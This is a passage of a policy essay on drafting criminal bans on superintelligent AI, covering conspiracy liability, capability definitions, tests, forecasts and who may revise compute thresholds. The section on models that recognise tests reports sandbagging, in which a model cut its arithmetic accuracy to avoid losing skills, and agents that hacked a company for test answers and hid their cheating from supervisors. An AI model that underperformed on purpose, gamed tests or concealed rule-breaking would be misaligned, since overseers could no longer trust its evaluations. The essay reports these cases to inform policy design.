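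Junior engineers would probably escape the bill's 20-year sentences. But a general federal law also makes it a crime to conspire to commit any federal crime, with a maximum of five years in prison. A prosecutor might use it against an engineer who had read the memo and kept working. An engineer who only cleaned data and thought it was for a chatbot should be safe, because she never agreed to build anything else.

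### Twenty years, "similar to" nuclear weapons

American laws on weapons of mass destruction already punish development, attempts and conspiracies alike:

| Statute | What it forbids | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Knowingly developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting or conspiring to | Life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Knowingly developing, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or attempting or conspiring to | Any number of years, with life or death if somebody dies |
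| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Taking part in, or knowingly supporting, a foreign terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme, or attempting or conspiring to | 20 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272 | Knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon, or attempting or conspiring to | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American ban, describe its 20-year maximum penalty in their one-page summary as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the comparison to news coverage rather than to the summary.

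The sponsors don't name the statute, but they probably had section 832(a) in mind, because it concerns nuclear weapons programmes and has the same maximum penalty. However, that section covers helping foreign terrorist powers. An American who tried to build an atomic bomb at home would face at least 25 years under the Atomic Energy Act, so the sponsors' penalty is milder than their comparison suggests.

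The sponsors' release, in the Orlando Advocate, doesn't explain how far a developer must go before it "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. The word "circumvent" is more worrying than "violate" because it might cover a company that deliberately stops a training run just below $10^{25}$ operations. It would be unfair to imprison anyone for doing that, since the company has obeyed the limit.

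Congress could define circumvention much more narrowly, as it did for cash reporting. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise forbid developers to split one training run into several smaller ones to avoid the limit. A company that actually trained a smaller model would not break this rule.

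The weapons laws can apply so early partly because they allow peaceful work. A scientist who grows anthrax to develop a vaccine isn't developing it "for use as a weapon". The American AI bill doesn't seem to make that distinction for precursors. Reason reports that it defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and recklessness is enough for a conviction. That could make it harsher than section 5 of the Terrorism Act in one respect, because a developer could go to prison without intending anyone to build a superintelligence.

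### The cost of starting early

The history of treason law also shows the danger of punishing plans. In 1683 prosecutors had only one witness against the politician Algernon Sidney, and the law required two. The judge let them use an unpublished manuscript from Sidney's study as the second witness, on the principle that to write is to act. Sidney was beheaded, and Parliament reversed his conviction six years later. A preparation offence that covered "any conduct" could criminalise an unpublished research plan.

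In the United States, the First Amendment protects people who argue in general terms for breaking the law. It would therefore protect an essay urging companies to build superintelligence, but not an agreement between three directors to build it. Prosecutors could still use the essay as evidence of intent in a later trial, which would give researchers another reason not to write frankly about what their work could lead to.

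A criminal investigation can harm researchers even if they are never convicted. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called the emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. The police noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. He never faced a weapons charge, but prosecutors accused him of fraud over about $250 worth of harmless bacteria. A judge dismissed the case four years later.

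AI researchers would be more exposed to this than biologists, because much of their ordinary work could look like preparation. Casar wants a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that his current bill uses the term once and never defines it. If an offence covered preparing for recursive self-improvement, a student who wrote a program to tune her own model's settings might wonder whether she was committing a crime.

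A ban should punish attempt and conspiracy but not preparation in general. For conspiracy, prosecutors should have to prove that somebody used or acquired computing power to carry out the agreement, so that nobody goes to prison just for writing a memo. The law could also list a few preparatory acts that are hard to commit innocently, such as hiding a large computing cluster from the regulator or splitting a training run to avoid the limit on computing power.

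In the example, the police couldn't arrest the directors in January or March, but they could in June, when the directors bought the chips, eight months before the main run. The delay seems acceptable for a project that needs 100,000 chips, but it would be riskier if researchers found a way to build superintelligence on computers they already owned.

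## Can a definition be tested before the banned system exists?

A jury could convict the directors of conspiracy by reading what they agreed to build, without anyone testing an AI system. An official who has to approve or refuse a training run needs more than that, because she must judge whether the finished system would meet the legal definition. How much the definition helps her depends on three things:

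- whether examiners can apply it to systems that exist today
- whether they would recognise a superintelligence as soon as somebody had built one
- whether they could get a warning before its training finished

A definition can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others. If a law banned any system that scored above 90% on a particular test, an examiner could apply the law today, but the score might have little to do with superintelligence. The definition "able to destroy humanity" describes what supporters of a ban fear, but nobody knows how to test for it safely.

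### Astra and the July agents under each draft

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 make good test cases because the company and outside testers have published a lot about both.

| Wording | GPT-6 Astra | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| US summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Arguably yes, since OpenAI's president said it might qualify as AGI | Probably not on the published evidence, which mostly concerns hacking and organising work |
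| US release of 23 September: exceeds humans across "most domains" | Unknown, because the release has no list of domains | Unknown, and the fair comparison would be with a human team |
| S. 2938: works alone for long periods, matches humans in most domains and could modify itself to escape control | Unknown, for the same reason | They worked for days without human direction, but the other two conditions are unproven |
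| UK bill: can seriously damage national security by overcoming the police, armed forces or other authorities | Arguable, because of its hacking ability | Unproven, because they broke into a company and not a public authority |
| Draft international agreement: could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| US precursor traits, as Reason describes them | Yes for hacking, arguable for AI research | Yes for hacking |
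| US pause: more than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Almost certainly yes | Almost certainly yes for the models they ran on |

OpenAI doesn't normally publish its training compute, but outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Astra very likely took at least that much.

The rules about weaker systems give fairly quick answers, but most definitions of superintelligence itself do not. The British result is the most surprising, because a system needs only one kind of ability to meet a definition that mentions defeating the armed forces. OpenAI has rated Astra at a level that can include breaking into many well-protected critical systems, and some police and government networks are presumably no better protected. A prosecutor would still have to show that the authorities couldn't do their jobs as a result and that the damage would be serious.

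Even the confident answers about whether Astra could destroy humanity are based on judgement, and no examiner has run a test that Astra failed. Judgement is good enough for a system well below the threshold, but examiners would also have to rely on it for a system close to the threshold, and they would agree much less.

### Reason's objection to the American bill

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November 2026 that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill makes a system illegal if it has even one of the listed precursor traits, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Both abilities are on the list, the second as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, so by the sponsors' account the bill already covers the leading companies' models.

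Schlangen accepts that people could argue about "greatly accelerate", but thinks that "automate" settles the matter because it "needs no adverb". A court might disagree and decide that a system automates AI research only if it does all of it by itself. Ordinary usage supports Schlangen, since most people would say that a washing machine automates laundry even though somebody still has to load it and fold the clothes.

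The best evidence on whether Anthropic's models automate AI research comes from METR's investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised one of METR's conclusions as "AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". So Anthropic's models probably don't automate AI research in the strict sense.

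Whether they "greatly accelerate" it is harder to say. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI by itself would then have raised the pace to about

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times the old one. METR thinks the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. A jury could reasonably call 2.6 "greatly" and 1.2 "slightly".

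The sponsors' best answer is that they meant to cover some existing abilities. Casar says in the release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces, that the bill "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as making biochemical weapons and "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On this view, a precursor rule that covered nothing in 2026 would be too late, and what Schlangen describes is intended, not a mistake.

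This is a fair answer on hacking. It is less convincing on research, because "instead of humans" describes AI that replaces researchers, while the wording Schlangen quotes also covers AI that helps them work much faster. If Casar wants to ban only AI that replaces researchers, Congress should delete "or greatly accelerate" and define automation by whether people still choose the aims and methods, as ControlAI's draft roughly does. If he wants to ban both, he should tell voters that the bill could make the leading companies' current models illegal to possess. Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection is weak, because laws against keeping explosives work the same way.

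The investigation also shows that even one trait of an existing system is hard to measure. METR had access to staff and confidential data, and it still took 11 weeks to produce an estimate of acceleration that ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, but a prosecutor would still cite them. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it included models the company hasn't released.

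Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended this by saying the details could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason to keep the details from the public, but a defendant facing 20 years in prison would be entitled to challenge them, so a court would need some way to hear the evidence in private.

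### Tests that run out

A regulator might also recognise a threshold only after a company has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the policy and her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

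Standard tests give faster answers, but they stop working as models improve. METR calls its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. That leaves a regulator with no trustworthy reading anywhere near 1,000 hours, the example of a legal limit in the discussion of margins. Suppose that an examiner had only five very long tasks and a model solved all of them. The lowest true success rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by

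$$p^5 = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.55$$

A perfect score could therefore come from a model that fails such tasks almost half the time.

The required success rate also greatly affects the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A one-hour legal limit would therefore have banned the model if the law used the 50% rate, but not if it used the 80% rate. A definition such as "can do tasks that take a specialist 1,000 hours" has to include the required success rate.

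Other tests have a fixed maximum score, and once models score near it, the test can't distinguish a model slightly better than the problems require from one that is vastly better. AI models solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, about 14 months after its launch. If a legislature had named the test in a bill on launch day, the threshold might have been useless by the time the law came into force.

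Examiners can write harder tests only up to a point, because they normally have to know the answer to each question or have a reliable way to check it. Some work far beyond human ability would still be easy to check. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language even if no mathematician could have found it, and examiners can run hacking software to see whether it gains access to a server.

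For other work, experts have to judge the answer. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but it won the game, which settled the question within hours. If an AI proposed an equally strange policy for preventing a recession, economists might reject a brilliant plan or accept a persuasive bad one, and a decade of results might not settle the argument. Test-writers therefore prefer questions with checkable answers, and their scores are most informative about the abilities that developers find easiest to train. METR gives the same warning about Anthropic's index, which measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

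This problem is much worse for some definitions than for others. To show that a system "exceeds" specialists in most domains, an examiner needs only tasks at the specialists' level, which specialists can write and mark. The examiner needs tests beyond human ability only if the law requires a system to "greatly" exceed specialists, or to be able to defeat everyone at once. The American bill's comparative wording has faults, but it makes the bill the easiest of the drafts to test.

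### Models that recognise a test

Examiners also assume that a system is trying to do well. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet some multiplication problems. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34% when it could read in a document that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it did too well. A legal threshold creates the same incentive on a larger scale, since the bills would require destroying a system that scored too high.

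A model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, ranked the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time. The July agents clearly knew they were being tested, because they attacked Hugging Face to find the answers. Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The incident shows models behaving strategically towards their examiners, although these agents were trying to score higher rather than hide their abilities.

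A high score is therefore much better evidence of a model's ability than a low score is of its inability. A model can't break into a computer without knowing how, but a model that fails to break in may lack the ability or may be concealing it.

An examiner can sometimes reveal an ability that a model is hiding by training the model further on correct answers. In 2024, Greenblatt and other researchers trained models to hide abilities and found that a few good examples were often enough to restore them. But somebody has to supply those examples, which may be impossible for a task that no person can do, so the method works least well on the systems a ban is meant to cover. A law should let a regulator refuse a licence because of one high score on an ability test, but should never treat a low score as proof that a system is safe.

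### Forecasting a model before training it

Developers can predict one property of an untrained model very well. This is its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words or fragments in the training data. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. It gives a loss of about 1.91 for a model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion words, and about 1.80 for the model in the earlier example, with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion words. The second model uses 100 times as much compute, and the typical probability it assigns to the correct next word is about 17%, compared with 15% for the first.

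An official can't tell from those numbers whether the larger model can break into a bank. Many tasks require every step in a long series to go right. If a task has 50 independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, it finishes the task with probability $p^{50}$. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 0.5% to about 60%. Smooth improvement at each step can therefore look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

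Companies have still had some success predicting a model's performance in advance. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it predicted the model's loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and its results on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. In 2024 Meta predicted how well its largest Llama 3 model would answer a set of school science questions. It first forecast how much probability the model would give to the right answers, then converted that into a score. The predicted score was only slightly too low.

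Both companies were forecasting results on tests where smaller models already showed some ability, so they had a trend to extend. OpenAI also reported an exception to the usual pattern, on a test in which models must judge whether a bet was wise given its odds, regardless of its result. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got it right. An official who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

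More recent evidence is less encouraging. A regulator who extended Anthropic's trend from October 2025 would have expected about half the progress the company made on its index over the following year. Specialists also underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the old trend may have been a bad guide from the start. Either way, a licence shouldn't depend on a forecast alone.

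Officials can improve a forecast during a training run by requiring tests of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save as they train it. The law could require a test when the model had used an eighth, a quarter and a half of its planned compute, and require the run to stop if any checkpoint reached a warning level. A partly trained model usually performs worse than it would after post-training, so the developer should have to give each checkpoint some post-training before the test. This takes a little time and compute, but it replaces one forecast covering the whole run with several shorter ones.

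### Acting without a test

A legislature that can't rely on tests or forecasts has several options. It can set a proxy threshold, such as the American bill's $10^{25}$ operations, so that officials have to show only that a developer exceeded it. It can instead presume that a system above the threshold is harmful and let the developer offer evidence that it isn't. It can also require the developer to show in advance that a planned system will stay below the legal limit.

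| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy threshold | Every large but harmless run | Dangerous systems that took less compute, or that combine many copies of a legal model |
| Presumption the developer can rebut | Harmless runs whose developers lack the evidence or money to rebut it | The same small systems, plus large ones whose developers argue well |
| Developer must show safety first | Probably the most, because any doubt counts against the developer | Systems for which the developer's argument was wrong, and secret projects |

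Under ControlAI's wording of Britain's draft bill, regulations may set test thresholds that count as evidence "(but not conclusive evidence)" that a developer has materially improved a precursor skill. This is a good way to use an imperfect test, because a court can give it less weight once models have saturated it. The underlying standard is weaker because it sets no minimum level. An improvement is "material" if an expert would call it a "meaningful increase", so a model that went from very poor at hacking to poor might qualify.

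The draft also requires the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to tell Parliament before making these regulations how each precaution would reduce the risk and why the precautions don't restrict more than they need to. Ministers would therefore have to publish their reasons for trusting a proxy, and critics could check those reasons.

Since 1962, drug companies have had to show American regulators that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. A drug company can make a small amount and test it on volunteers, but an AI developer who trains a model in order to test it has already done the dangerous part. The American bill would require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system, the Los Angeles Times reports, but approval at that stage alone comes too late. The strongest models METR studied at Anthropic were unreleased, and the company's researchers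 were already using them. A developer should have to make its case for a model before training it, using small trial runs, a fixed limit on compute and a plan for testing checkpoints.

Courts won't accept the same burden in a criminal trial. ControlAI's defence for individuals who took part unwittingly helps only those who can "show" it applies to them. In 2001 the House of Lords considered a drug law that required a man caught with a bag of cocaine to "prove" he didn't know what was in it. Most of the judges thought that, to protect the presumption of innocence, "prove" should require him only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. A judge would probably treat "show" the same way when the penalty is life in prison. The presumption of innocence doesn't protect an applicant for a licence, so a legislature can put the full burden on the applicant.

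### How to check a proxy

Nobody can check a compute limit against superintelligences, because none exist. Researchers can check it against lesser abilities that some models have reached, such as OpenAI's Critical level of hacking. They would take the compute figures that developers recorded before each training run, work out which runs a given limit would have stopped, and compare that with what the finished models could do. The check should include unreleased models, and the researchers should fix the limit before they see the results so that they can't pick whichever number fits.

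Suppose companies plan 1,000 runs, ten of which would produce the dangerous ability. A limit that stops nine of those ten and 99 of the 990 harmless runs would stop 108 runs, of which only about 8% would have been dangerous. A regulator might accept 99 false alarms if they caused only delay and paperwork, but a criminal court could not convict on a presumption that is wrong 92% of the time. Supporters of a ban would worry more about the one dangerous run that the limit misses.

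Showing that a proxy rarely misses dangerous models takes a lot of data. If researchers found ten dangerous models and the limit would have stopped all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper bound below 5% would take about 60 dangerous models without a single miss, and the models would have to be reasonably independent, not versions of the same one. The world doesn't have 60 independent models at the Critical level, and nobody should train more of them to get this data.

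## Who should decide what counts, and how is the definition updated?

A regulator who finds that a compute limit misses dangerous models needs to change the limit quickly, and legislatures are slow. A common solution is to put the prohibition in the main text of a law or treaty and the numerical limits in a technical annex, which an expert body can change without amending the main text.

Some agreements don't need to update their limits. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit could stay the same because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. A compute limit needs regular revision because the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses and leave many other details to annexes.

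### Who could move the line under each draft

| Draft | Who could tighten a limit | Who could loosen it | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bill | The secretary of the new department, once a year | The same secretary | The sponsors' summary mentions no waiver |
| British draft | The Home Secretary, by regulations | The Home Secretary, by regulations | Nobody |
| Draft international agreement | The head of its technical body, for 30 days; after that, the United States and China must both agree | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | The technical body, with the same vetoes |

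In the American bill, the annual adjustment applies to the $10^{25}$ threshold for "advanced" AI. Sanders and Casar would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board to give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". In a later release, in the Orlando Advocate, they promise safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", but they also describe the department as only "advised by" those scientists, so the secretary can ignore their advice.

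A president who opposed the ban could appoint that secretary. The Standard notes that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Unless the bill limits the size or direction of the adjustment, a secretary who agreed with that order could raise the threshold to $10^{28}$ and end most of the pause without a vote in Congress.

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 prevents this. According to Congress Docket, the bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at $10^{26}$ operations, and the Energy Secretary can replace that definition only with a rule that Congress approves. But if training efficiency tripled every year and Congress took two years to approve a rule, developers could by then use $10^{26}$ operations to match a model that once took $9 \times 10^{26}$. Congress could choose a faster procedure later, since the bill, according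 to Congress.wiki's text, gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

Under ControlAI's British draft, the Home Secretary would decide what counts as a precursor, without an expert panel. The Home Secretary would have to consider "the best available scientific and technical evidence" when prescribing precautions, and review the published reasons for them at least every six months. Another public authority could be allowed to carry out inspections, but the Home Secretary couldn't give it the power to decide what counts as a precursor.

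The draft agreement gives its technical body more independence. A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The technical body can exempt safe uses even above the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. An Executive Council sits above the technical body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Other countries could join its discussions by invitation but couldn't vote.

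### How the chemical weapons treaty adds a chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an Annex on Chemicals that sorts substances into three schedules. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if a single member votes against it, but states can change the schedules by a simpler procedure:

- A member state proposes a change, and the head of the treaty's organisation has up to 60 days to evaluate it.
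- The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that members accept or reject it.
- If no member objects to the recommendation within another 90 days, it stands.
- If somebody objects, all the members decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus.
- An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later.

If everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody objects, this takes 420 days. An AI whose abilities doubled every four months would become about 11 times as capable in that time.

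States first changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that wasn't on the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal. The convention's members adopted versions of both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

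The delay did less harm than it might have, because the treaty's general-purpose criterion already banned using Novichok as a weapon. A superintelligence treaty needs a similarly broad prohibition in its main text, so that a government can't defend a project by arguing that the annex doesn't yet list its method.

### How Europe can designate a model

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the condition for systemic risk, normally by passing $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission can reject a company's argument that its model is an exception.

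The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. It can act on its own or after an alert from a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. A company can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision.

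The Commission can change the threshold itself by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The EU's treaties let the Commission change only "non-essential" parts of a law this way.

Designation would help a superintelligence ban cover small models with dangerous abilities. But the European version leads to extra duties and possible fines, not prison. If designation made it a crime to possess a model, the model's owner would need a short grace period, as would a laboratory that had built a superintelligence by accident.

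### How America bans a new drug in a month

American officials can temporarily add a substance to the drug schedules if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General, who delegates the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration, must consider how people are abusing the drug and the risk to public health, and must give 30 days' notice. The temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. Permanent scheduling requires a fuller scientific and medical review.

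Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making "Euphoria", a temporarily banned stimulant. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally let an official decide what was a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had told the Attorney General what to consider and when to act, and defendants could challenge the ban at trial.

A month's notice would be too long to stop a training run. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 30 days, 26 times the American bill's threshold. But it would be unfair to imprison its owners for breaking a rule that officials had published the same day.

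The regulator should be able to lower a limit immediately and order every developer above it to pause, but criminal liability should generally begin only after 30 days. The exception is a developer that ignores a pause order addressed specifically to it, which could be prosecuted at once because it would know exactly what it had to do. Nobody should be liable for the part of a training run completed while it was legal.

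### Can officials define a crime?

The non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. In practice, Congress can let officials fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute under the doctrine since 1935, and it rejected another challenge by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

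Congress might have to give officials more specific instructions when breaking their rules is a crime. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Touby* because the drug law was specific enough under either standard. Telling officials to adjust the compute threshold "as appropriate" would be legally riskier than telling them to keep it at the level where models can carry out certain listed attacks. Congress could also set a range, such as $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, and let officials move the threshold only within it.

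*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects who interprets the words in the ban's main text. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

The American bill should expressly tell the secretary to publish a list of the domains that "most domains" refers to. Suppose the new department published a list of 100 domains and said that "most" meant 51 of them. If Congress hadn't expressly asked for a list, a judge could reject it and adopt a different reading, perhaps years after companies had started relying on it. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency the power to define a particular term, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within that power.

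British courts can't strike down an Act for delegating too much, so resistance to broad delegation comes from Parliament. Members can only accept or reject ministers' regulations, not amend them. Under the "negative" procedure, regulations stand unless either House votes against them, which the Commons last did in 1979. Under the "affirmative" procedure, both Houses must approve them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has repeatedly objected to ministers creating criminal offences by regulation.

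ControlAI's draft would probably provoke that objection. It requires the stricter affirmative procedure for adding a precursor skill, and ControlAI clearly meant to require the same for adding an accelerant, such as automated AI research. But subsection (5), which sets the procedure for accelerants, contains a numbering mistake. It applies the affirmative procedure to regulations made under itself instead of under subsection (4), which gives the power to add accelerants. Read literally, the draft would let a Home Secretary use the negative procedure to name a new area of research, and anyone who intentionally pursued it could face life in prison.

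Parliament does sometimes let ministers decide what a criminal law covers. The government introduced the *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) in June 2026, and by 19 August UK Parliament listed it as an Act. The published bill lets a minister designate a body by regulations if the minister "reasonably believes" that it has been involved in threats from a foreign power. Some conduct connected with that body then becomes a crime. A designated organisation already exists, but a minister who names a future research goal might cover work that nobody has thought of yet.

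A duty to consult experts doesn't limit a minister much if the minister picks the experts. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, an earlier proposal from the House of Lords, would have let a minister amend some of its duties after consulting "such persons as he or she considers appropriate". A ban should instead require the minister to consult a named panel and to publish the panel's advice before Parliament votes.

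### Choosing the experts

Many leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies that a ban would restrict, or own shares in them. A panel setting the ban's limit might misjudge new training methods without these experts, but if they dominated it, they might keep finding that the limit could safely go up. Campaigners who thought that any progress in AI risked extinction could also capture the panel and lower the limit until it blocked the work of ordinary software companies.

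Ministers can also put pressure on a panel. In 2009 the British Home Secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's drug advisory council after he argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary would decide what counts as a precursor. Members of an AI panel should have fixed terms, several bodies should appoint them, and nobody should be able to remove them for their opinions. They should also give up any shares in AI companies and publish their votes and their reasons.

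In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built AGI, a private panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The announcement didn't name the experts or explain how they would vote.

In April 2026 the companies changed the deal so that the payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. This removed the panel's main job before it had announced any verdict. Four months later, OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might qualify as AGI, the kind of claim the panel was supposed to check. The companies evidently preferred a fixed date to arguing over a definition. A legislature can't substitute a date for a definition, because nobody knows when a model will become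 dangerous. But it can stop the companies from abolishing the panel when a decision is coming.

Experts may also need to keep their tests secret, since a developer who saw the questions could train a model to pass. ControlAI's draft lets inspectors test a model without the developer watching and forbids the developer from keeping the detailed results. The Home Secretary could publish only general conclusions. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes a mistaken test very hard to challenge.

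For a licence decision, a lawyer and an independent scientist with security clearance could check the test on the developer's behalf, and the panel could publish old tests when it replaced them. British courts can consider secret evidence in some civil cases, but in a criminal trial prosecutors can't rely on evidence that the defence never sees. They would have to disclose the test or prove the case without it.

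### How many votes should it take?

Experts will disagree, so the voting rule can matter as much as the choice of members. Suppose a panel has nine members. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous system and a 20% chance of wrongly calling a harmless one dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least $k$ of them vote to stop a system is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{9} \binom{9}{i} p^i (1-p)^{9-i}$$

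where $p$ is 0.7 for a dangerous system and 0.2 for a harmless one.

| Votes needed to stop a system | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.6% | 26% |
| Five | 90% | 2% |
| Six | 73% | 0.3% |
| All nine | 4% | Almost zero |

Real experts read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would do worse than one whose members make mistakes independently. Still, a rule that required unanimity to stop a system would be nearly useless. Three votes should be enough for a short pause, since a mistaken pause would delay a developer by only a few weeks. Lowering the limit for everyone should take five votes. Raising it should take seven, because a developer can't undo the training of a dangerous model once copies of the weights exist.

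The draft agreement comes close to requiring unanimity, because either the United States or China can block a change. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quick and realistic, since no agreement would work without both countries. But if the Director-General urgently lowers a threshold and the two governments can't agree whether to keep the change, the old, looser threshold returns after 30 days.

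The chemical weapons treaty handles an objection better by sending the question to all its members. The United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted on AI, but they might accept a longer emergency period, in which a lower limit could last six months unless both voted to end it sooner. Either country might abuse this by persuading a friendly Director-General to stop a rival's project, though the same limit would apply to its own companies.

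Deadlock on the panel would matter less if the limit fell automatically. A law could cut the limit by two-thirds each year, in line with the common estimate that efficiency triples annually, unless the panel voted for a different figure. The limit would then keep falling even while experts disagreed about whether efficiency grows threefold or sixtyfold a year.

A legislature could go further and let officials lower the limit but not raise it, so that raising it would take a new law. This would prevent a hostile secretary from undoing the ban. But after ten annual cuts of two-thirds, a limit of $10^{25}$ operations would be about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$, which a single H100 chip could perform in two days. By then the law would cover students training small models for a class. The statute should therefore set a minimum below which officials cannot lower the limit on their own. Going below that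 minimum, or raising the limit again, should require both the panel's seven votes and the legislature's approval.
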